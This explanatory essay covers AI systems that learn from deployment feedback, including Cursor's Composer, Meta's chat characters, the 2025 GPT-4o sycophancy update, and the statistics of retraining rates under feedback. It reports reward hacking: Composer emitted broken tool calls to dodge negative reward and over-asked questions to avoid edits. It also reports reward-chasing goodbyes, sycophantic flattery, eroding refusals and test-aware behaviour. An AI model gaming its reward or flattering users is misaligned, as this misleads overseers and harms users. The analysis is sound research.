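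The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and almost all the suggestions it cut were ones they would have rejected. If the earlier acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell by about 30%.

When the model shows no suggestion, the reward gives no information about whether the user would have accepted one. If the model stops making some kind of suggestion, it stops getting data on it, just as the police in the urn model record no crime where they don't patrol. Policy gradient methods limit this problem by keeping the model's choices partly random. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. If programmers came to accept suggestions out of habit, p would rise and the model would show more of them, which is a positive gain. Jackson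 and colleagues don't report measuring such a change.

### Composer

Cursor's Composer model carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, online by late March 2026) describes a training loop that can release a new version every five hours. Users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

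Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, as it did those for Tab, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

It also describes two faults that developed in the loop. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. The company originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

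Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. An attempt with a probability p of success has an average reward of 2p − 1, which is negative if p is below a half, while a discarded attempt counts as zero. Tab's designers gave silence a reward of zero so that the model would hold back weak suggestions. Composer's training accidentally created a similar way to avoid a negative reward by discarding the data from broken calls. Whenever training made a failed attempt less likely, it made the alternatives more likely, including broken calls, even though it never rewarded those directly. The company fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the fault was discovered.

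The second fault was that Composer came to edit code less often. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it increasingly asked clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many, so nothing in it countered the fall in editing. Staff who were monitoring the editing rate noticed the fall and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

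Both faults could have occurred even if programmers had never changed how they reacted, because the model's actions affected which of its failures counted against it. Similar faults occur in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that the model started to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, until the researchers added further rewards.

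Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. In these two cases it didn't, and the company's staff had to correct it.

### Have programmers' habits changed?

The closest thing to a measurement is the history of CursorBench, a set of test tasks that Cursor takes from its own engineers' work. Tasks in the third version require changes to more than twice as many files and lines of code as tasks in earlier versions. Cursor also reports that developers increasingly give the assistant long-running commands, experiments to monitor and data to analyse.

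This suggests that people delegate larger jobs as assistants improve, but it doesn't show how much Cursor's updates contributed. The company chose harder tasks partly so that the benchmark would keep up with better models, and competing assistants improved over the same period. Cursor's live comparisons don't show it either, because they wouldn't detect a change in habits that all groups share.

Larger jobs will also slow the feedback loop. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to an assistant only every few hours, giving less frequent but clearer feedback on a finished result. If a reaction takes ten hours to arrive and the company still releases a version every five hours, the reaction will be to a model two versions old. This delay can cause overshoot if the updates are large.

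### Why chatbots learn more slowly

Users respond to every suggestion Tab shows, but most chatbot replies get no rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages. They used such data to train a second model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then trained the assistant on these predictions together with scores for helpfulness and safety.

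In a live test, giving the hearts a small weight raised their rate by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell at both weights, and more at the higher one. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. Users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, and models trained too hard on this signal imitated those goodbyes instead of becoming more useful. They kept adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to their replies.

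*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs about once a month. Meta refined the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Paid annotators supplied the main reward, while users' behaviour supplied further signals, such as whether they continued a conversation. Seven of the eight post-launch versions increased engagement in week-long tests.

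Version 12, the exception, shows what can happen when an update goes too far. A reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a new version to score higher than its predecessor about 60% of the time, and treat anything above 65% as a warning. In effect, this limits the size of each update, as measured by the reward model's scores.

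### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates ChatGPT less often. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year when one of them made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

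The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Meta's experiment with hearts shows the same trade-off, since putting more weight on users' approval left less weight for helpfulness. OpenAI also found cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it generally does.

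The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus made a first repair through the prompt, the part of the assistant that can be changed fastest, and the full correction by replacing the model, which is slower.

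OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. OpenAI later added that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. Like Cursor's account of larger programming tasks, this later remark describes a change in habits but does not measure its cause.

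### Fast feedback and fast correction

| | Composer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | as little as five hours | two to three months on average |
| Reaction used | edits kept, follow-up messages | thumbs up or down, among other signals |
| Fault | broken tool calls, too few edits | sycophancy |
| How staff found it | monitoring, for the edits | early use after release |
| Correction | changed the reward | new system prompt, then the old version |

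Correcting a fault takes the time to notice it plus the time to replace the model. OpenAI took about two days to notice the fault and one more to replace the model. Cursor can release a corrected version within hours, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either fault lasted before anyone noticed it.

Frequent small updates can also make a fault harder to notice. If the editing rate fell by 1% with each version, and a new version came out every five hours, the rate would fall by about 29% in a week. Restoring the previous version would then reverse only the last 1% fall. OpenAI's problem arrived in a single update, so it was easy to notice and the company could return to a version without the problem.

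More frequent training on ratings would have increased the sycophancy, because users in the trial liked the model. Faster retraining helps when users give a fault lower ratings, or when somebody monitors a separate measure that penalizes it. The incident covers only one cycle of feedback and retraining, so it can't show whether people who got used to flattery would have rated it even more highly. If they had, training would have rewarded the model for influencing its users.

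### Safety tests that go out of date

Developers and government institutes usually test a model before release, and the results remain valid as long as users get the model that was tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the results stop being valid when the model's weights change during use. A model's refusal to help with dangerous requests depends on the same weights as its other abilities, so learning to please users could gradually weaken it. For example, if most people who push back against a refusal have legitimate reasons, a model that learns from their satisfaction could come to refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it.

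Such a change could be too gradual for routine tests to detect. Suppose a model starts by refusing 99% of dangerous requests and each five-hour update lowers this rate by 0.05 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.3 points, so comparing successive versions would not reveal the decline. After a month and 144 updates, the rate would have fallen by about 7 points, which a comparison with the original model would easily reveal.

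One response is to limit how far the model can change. The Oxford initiative suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, and to be retested if they exceed it. The reference has to stay fixed, or the limit moves along with the model. Meta, for example, trained its characters with a penalty on their distance from a reference model, but that reference was a moving average of earlier checkpoints. A small average distance can also hide a large change in rare situations. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a model could reverse its answers to all of them and barely change the average distance over ordinary requests. The 70% reduction that Tiwari and colleagues measured is therefore encouraging for the preservation of skills, but it doesn't show that the model stays safe.

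Another approach is to keep what the assistant learns in readable text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on models that learn after deployment, points out that people or other models can then inspect a memory, filter it and delete what is harmful. Nobody yet knows how to remove a harmful pattern from weights as reliably. But readable memory doesn't keep old tests valid, because after months of use an assistant's behaviour may depend on a long history that testers would find hard to reproduce before release. Text files are also easy to copy, so harmful instructions could spread from one assistant to another. The essay expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be sufficient if updates are readable and limited in size.

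The most direct response is to keep testing. Cursor tests each Composer version before release, which shows that frequent checks are feasible, but the company describes these tests as a guard against the model getting worse and doesn't mention testing for dangerous abilities. Thorough safety tests cost more, and some need human experts. The model could also learn from the tests themselves and behave well only when a conversation resembles one, a risk developers could reduce by excluding test conversations from training. The Oxford initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to check the internal mechanisms behind refusals after every update, but acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

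Learning in deployment could also improve safety, because a developer who sees a model misbehave in a new situation could retrain it quickly. According to the essay, this may work less well for values than for skills. Composer's faults suggest that it also works only if somebody is measuring the behaviour that goes wrong.

### Which assistants learned from users in late 2026

In January 2026 the Oxford initiative illustrated its argument with a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions, and judged that frontier models were still far from learning this way at scale. Cursor's models already came close to this assistant, although they changed through tested updates rather than during each conversation.

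It is unclear whether Composer still learns every five hours. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) appeared in February, and Composer 2.5 followed by mid-May. Smith (2026) reported the product's new name in December, in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. In early December, Cursor's *Composer* page still listed the post about the five-hour loop and showed Composer 2.5 as the current model, but it did not indicate whether the loop was running.

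Other companies offer slower versions. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that business customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform can have experts rate an assistant's work and use the ratings in its next round of improvement. Customers can also train some models on their own data by reinforcement learning. Each customer decides when to adopt a new version.

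The usual approach for personal assistants in November 2026 was still to update memories or stored skills and leave the weights fixed, according to *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026). One obstacle to training the weights is that a single user gives at most one reaction per task and can't be expected to judge several attempts at it. Tan and colleagues have the assistant make further attempts in an isolated copy of the task and score them itself, using the user's one reaction as a guide. The extra attempts help only if their benefit outweighs the harm from errors in the assistant's scores.

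## How fast to learn, and how to tell whether the model caused a shift

Small updates keep a learner from overreacting to random errors and to changes it has caused. They also make it slow to follow changes that have outside causes, such as a new kind of scam. The right speed therefore depends partly on how strongly the model affects the data, which operators can rarely tell from their ordinary records.

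### Lag and noise

Suppose first that the model has no effect on its environment. The target x moves by v at every update, and the learner observes it with an independent random error of variance σ². Each update closes a fraction η of the gap, so the gap stops growing once η times the gap equals v. The learner then trails the target by v/η. Noise adds a variance of about ησ²/2, as in the earlier calculation for constant steps. The mean squared error is therefore about

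v²/η² + ησ²/2

Its derivative, −2v²/η³ + σ²/2, is zero at

η = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

If v = 0.01 and σ = 1, the best rate is about 0.074.

| Rate η | Lag | Typical error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.074 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Because of the cube root, the best rate is only four times as high for a target that moves eight times as fast. The formula assumes that the target moves steadily in one direction. If it instead wanders at random by the same typical distance per update, many of its moves cancel, and the best rate is about v/σ, or 0.01 in this example.

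A cleverer method may not improve much on a well-chosen constant step. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, considers all paths whose squared movements add up to a given total. The result applies to a single parameter with normally distributed noise, over a certain range of movement. In that setting, the worst-case error of a constant step grows with noise and movement at the same rate as that of the best possible method, even one that can use all later observations in its estimates. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so they describe how the error scales better than its size.

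Noise does more damage when errors persist, for example when one large spam campaign distorts several batches in a row. If the correlation between errors halves with each update, the best step in Khodadadian's bound shrinks by a factor of 1.4 and the bound on the squared error doubles.

Operators rarely know v or σ in advance. Khodadadian therefore runs several learners in parallel, with step sizes of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and gives more weight to those with the smallest total error so far. Eleven learners are enough for 1,000 updates. The method needs a separate, unbiased observation of the target in every round, which a spam filter's operator might get by having people label a random sample of messages. The method's guarantee also assumes that the learner doesn't influence the target, so it covers only changes that the learner didn't cause.

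### The best rate with feedback

Now let the environment respond to the model before each update, as in the running example, while outside causes move the constant a by u per update. The fixed point a/(1 − κ) moves by u/(1 − κ), and each update closes a fraction η(1 − κ) of the distance to it. Balancing lag against noise as before gives

η = (4u²/σ²)^(1/3)/(1 − κ)

which is the rate without feedback divided by 1 − κ. The table uses u = 0.01 and σ = 1.

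| Gain κ | Best rate η | Stable for η below | Typical distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.074 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 20 | 2.4 |

In this example, the best rate for tracking is far below the stability limit, so the operator doesn't have to choose between tracking and stability. But an operator who ignored the feedback and used the formula without dividing by 1 − κ would set η four times too high at κ = −3, and the loop would become unstable once outside causes moved a by more than 0.18σ per update. At κ = 0.9, the same mistake would make the learner ten times too slow. The operator couldn't tell the three rows apart by prediction error, because the typical gap between the model and the average data is 0.24 in each.

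*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) finds the same cube-root rule for models with many parameters. It also extends its guarantees to data that depend on both time and the model, if the learner aims for the current performatively stable model. To approach that model sooner, the paper recommends starting with large steps and repeatedly moving the step size halfway to its best long-run value.

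Delay can make the learning rate needed for tracking too high for the loop to be stable. Suppose that κ = −3, the learner updates daily, and its records are a week old. The loop is then stable only if η is below about 0.05. If outside causes move a by 0.13σ a day, tracking it would require η of about 0.1 without the delay. The operator then has to get fresher data or weaken the feedback.

### Mixtures of self-caused and outside change

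*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that can shift both because of the deployed model and for unrelated reasons. A share 1 − α of the data responds to the model through a fixed distribution map, as in Perdomo and colleagues' theory. The remaining share α comes from an outside distribution that may change over time but doesn't depend on the model.

The outside share weakens the feedback because only the rest of the data responds to the model. Each full refit multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this ratio is below 1, even if εβ/γ is not. In the running example, the gain shrinks from κ to (1 − α)κ, with κ = −3 in the table.

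| Outside share α | Remaining gain | Full refitting | Movement of the stable model per unit of outside change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.7 | diverges | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | diverges | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | settles | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | settles at once | 1.00 |

A larger outside share therefore makes the loop easier to stabilise, but the stable model then moves further when outside conditions change. If the outside data move by 1 every round, a fully refitted model trails the stable one by about 0.3 at α = 0.8 and by 1 at α = 1.

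Lee and Zrnic compare the learner's loss in each round with that of the stable model for the same round. For full refitting, they prove that the total excess loss, or regret, is at most proportional to the learner's initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. If outside conditions keep changing at a steady pace, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average excess need not fall. The guarantee is weaker for a learner that takes ever smaller gradient steps on single data points. It ensures a vanishing average excess only if the stable model's movements shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the round number.

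In a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, Lee and Zrnic let the outside share decline at different speeds. Keeping that share high for longer increased regret when the outside data jumped at random every round, but reduced it when the outside data stayed fixed. The model does not include outside events that change how people respond, such as a new tool that lets spammers rewrite their messages faster.

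### Why ordinary records rarely reveal the cause

Setting the rate by these formulas requires an estimate of the gain κ. In the running example, the records contain the model θ and the data x at each update. Any assumed value of κ fits these records perfectly if the outside changes are a = x − κθ, so more records of the same kind can't determine κ. If x and θ have both been rising by 0.01 per update, a may be rising by 0.01 with no feedback, or by 0.005 with κ = 0.5.

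An operator could assume that outside change is smooth and look for jumps in the data after each release. But operators often release a new model because the data have just changed, so a jump may have the same outside cause as the release.

Records from the ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, show how misleading such comparisons can be. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, looked at clicks on the second ad above the search results. Users clicked on it more often when the system had predicted many clicks for the first ad (7.5%) than when it had predicted few (6.2%). The comparison reversed after they split the pages by the system's prediction for the second ad itself:

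| Predicted clicks on the first ad | All pages | Few clicks predicted for the second ad | Many clicks predicted for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| Many | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

This is probably because people searching for something to buy click more on every ad. Once the split roughly accounts for this, a popular first ad seems to take clicks from the second. Bottou and colleagues warn that some other, unrecorded factor could reverse the conclusion again.

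### Random changes to the model

Varying the model at random makes it possible to separate its effect from outside causes. Suppose the operator raises θ by δ for a random half of users and lowers it by δ for the rest. Outside changes affect both halves equally, so the difference between the halves' average data, divided by 2δ, estimates κ. With n observations in total, the typical error of this estimate is σ/(δ√n). If σ = 1, estimating κ to within about 0.1 takes 10,000 observations when δ = 0.1 and a million when δ = 0.01.

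Lee and Zrnic use a similar comparison to search for the performatively optimal model. Their method deploys two slightly different models, measures each one's loss on the data it produces, and moves toward the better one.

The estimate of κ assumes that people respond only to the version they meet and do so before the measurement ends. It fails if spammers who face one version pass their tricks to spammers who face the other, because the two halves then become more alike. It also applies only to small changes to the model.

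Randomisation may be unacceptable when predictions have serious consequences. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* argues that it would be highly unethical to deploy several models to different populations only to learn how people respond. This objection applies much more strongly to assigning interest rates at random than to slightly reordering a list of videos.

### Comparison groups and staggered releases

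An operator can also keep a random group of users on an old version. If the data shift by 1.6 among users of the new version and by 1 among users of the old one, the update caused about 0.6 of the shift. This comparison measures only the effect of the update, because the old version still influences its own users. Measuring the whole effect of having a model requires a group with no model, which would be hard to justify for a spam filter.

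The groups also have to be separate, and those in the Los Angeles policing trial were not. Advertising has a similar problem. Bottou and colleagues note that users are easy to split at random, but each auction involves several advertisers, so advertisers in different groups would compete with one another. They think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

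In a staggered release, every group eventually gets the new model, but at different times. Suppose ten cities get it in random order, one a week. Each week, the operator can compare cities that have the model with cities still waiting for it, and see how the effect changes with time since release. The order needs to be random because if the operator starts with the cities where complaints are rising, the outside causes of those complaints will look like effects of the model. The comparison is also biased if people in the waiting cities react before the model arrives. It ends when the last city gets the model. By then the first city has had it for only nine weeks, so the method misses slower effects.

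### Alternating predictions

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether predictions attract or repel similar cases. The test replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, it might label cases with a feature value above zero as class 1 and all others as class 0, then swap the labels after 1,000 cases. If correct predictions attract more cases of the same kind, their frequency should rise more while the pattern labels them correctly than while it labels them wrongly. A statistical test compares the changes under correct and wrong labels. Slow outside trends affect both, so they should largely cancel.

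Tests of the method used simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Longer periods between swaps made feedback easier to detect. Sudden outside shifts did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Without feedback, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments, although the statistical test's threshold was 1%. A positive result would therefore need confirmation.

The method can fail in several ways:

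- An outside trend that carries cases from one part of the pattern to another before a swap can look like feedback, or hide it.
- If an ordinary model handles some of the cases, it may already have pushed the data to a stable state, leaving little change to detect. With one such model, detection fell noticeably when it handled a quarter of the cases.
- The method missed all feedback in a set of credit card records in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

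It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, and Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback to test it on. ADWIN, a standard tool for detecting changes in data, was better at noticing weak feedback when paired with a model that caused it, but it can't tell whether the model or something else caused a shift.

### Learning from past predictions

If an operator has recorded each prediction along with its outcome, those records may be enough to tell whether the model caused a shift. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) train a second model to predict the outcome from a person's features and the prediction that person received. The operator can use this second model to estimate what would happen under a new predictive model before deploying it.

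This usually fails if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. Suppose that the time people watch a video equals its quality q plus half the predicted time, and the deployed model predicts 2q. Watch time is then always 2q, which would also be true if predictions had no effect and quality counted double. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records can separate the two explanations:

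- **Random predictions.** If the operator adds noise to predictions, for example to protect privacy, the effect of the noise on outcomes reveals the effect of predictions.
- **A complex model.** If watch time depends on quality in a straight line but the model's predictions also contain a q² term, any curvature in watch time must come from the predictions.
- **A cutoff.** If predictions jump from "reject" to "accept" at some score, people just above and below it are nearly alike, so a jump in their outcomes shows the effect of the prediction.

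The complex-model and cutoff approaches both assume that features and predictions have separate effects on the outcome, which are added together. The cutoff approach also requires outcomes to vary smoothly with the features. Without the first assumption, it can estimate the effect of predictions only near the cutoff.

In simulations based on census records, giving the second model the past predictions made its forecasts less accurate when those predictions were a simple fixed function of the features. In each of the three situations above, adding the past predictions made its forecasts about as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new deployment. Errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend gradual changes.

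The method covers predictions that change outcomes, such as a loan decision that affects whether a borrower can repay. It doesn't cover cases where people change their own features, as spammers do when they rewrite messages, or where a prediction about one person affects another's outcome. The ICLR post still describes feedback through outcomes as the most promising type for practical research, because organisations already make decisions that can supply the data.

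### Estimating advertisers' slow reactions

All these methods work poorly when reactions take months. Bottou and colleagues proposed calculating such reactions from quick experiments and an assumption about what people want. For example, advertisers on Bing bid for clicks, and Bing ranks ads by bid times estimated click probability. If Bing changes how it estimates these probabilities, advertisers will eventually change their bids.

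The method has three steps:

1. The operator multiplies the estimated probabilities by small random factors. This has the same effect on the ranking as changing the bids, so it shows how many clicks each advertiser would gain or lose with a different bid, and at what cost. Prices are still based on the real bids.
2. The operator infers what a click is worth to each advertiser. If a slightly higher bid would bring ten more clicks for $8 more, and the advertiser has chosen not to raise it, a click is probably worth about $0.80.
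3. The operator calculates which bids would suit the advertisers best after a small change to the system. Each advertiser's best bid depends on the others' bids, so this means solving a set of equations for all of them together.

The last step gives the equivalent of the feedback gain κ for each advertiser. Adding the effect of the new bids to the direct effect of the change gives an estimate of the change's long-run effect without waiting for advertisers to react.

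The calculation assumes that advertisers have already found bids that suit them, and that the operator changes the system slowly enough for them to keep up. Bottou and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for the most active advertisers, who have probably tried small changes to their bids. The calculation doesn't work for advertisers whose ads rarely appear, and it gives only a minimum value for those who bid extremely high to win every auction. It also leaves out advertisers who might join after the change and can't predict what advertisers will do if no bid gives them a satisfactory return. Bottou and colleagues don't compare the calculated reactions with bids that advertisers later made.

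### Practical controls

Averaging the last n batches of data is another way to slow a learner down. When the target moves steadily, the average trails it by about nv/2 and has a noise variance of σ²/n, the same as a learner with a step size of 2/n. In the first example of this section, the best n is about 27. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* that momentum, a common training technique that averages recent gradients, can be a poor choice when the target moves.

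Data from before the model's deployment act like a fixed outside share in Lee and Zrnic's mixture. If they make up half of each training set, they halve the gain. With κ = 1.5, the gain falls to 0.75, so the loop settles instead of running away. If a = 4 and the old data are also at 4, the model settles at 16 while current data are at 28, so its predictions are badly wrong. Even with no feedback, a model trained half on old data permanently misses half of any outside change. Old data are therefore most useful for facts that rarely change, or as a reference for measuring how far the live data have moved.

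Evaluation may need a much longer interval than retraining. Suppose users cover 2% of the remaining distance to their new habits each week. A test will show 8% of the final effect after four weeks, 15% after eight and 65% after a year. An effect that kept growing at its initial pace would reach 16% after eight weeks, so it would be hard to tell from a two-month test whether habits will settle or keep changing.

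Waiting a year between updates would leave most models badly out of date. An operator can instead update frequently but keep a small random group of users on a fixed version for a year. If the group receiving updates is very large, 1,600 users on the fixed version are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at about two standard errors. Those 1,600 users would miss a year of improvements, except for urgent safety fixes, which the operator would still have to give them. Each fix would make the comparison harder to interpret.
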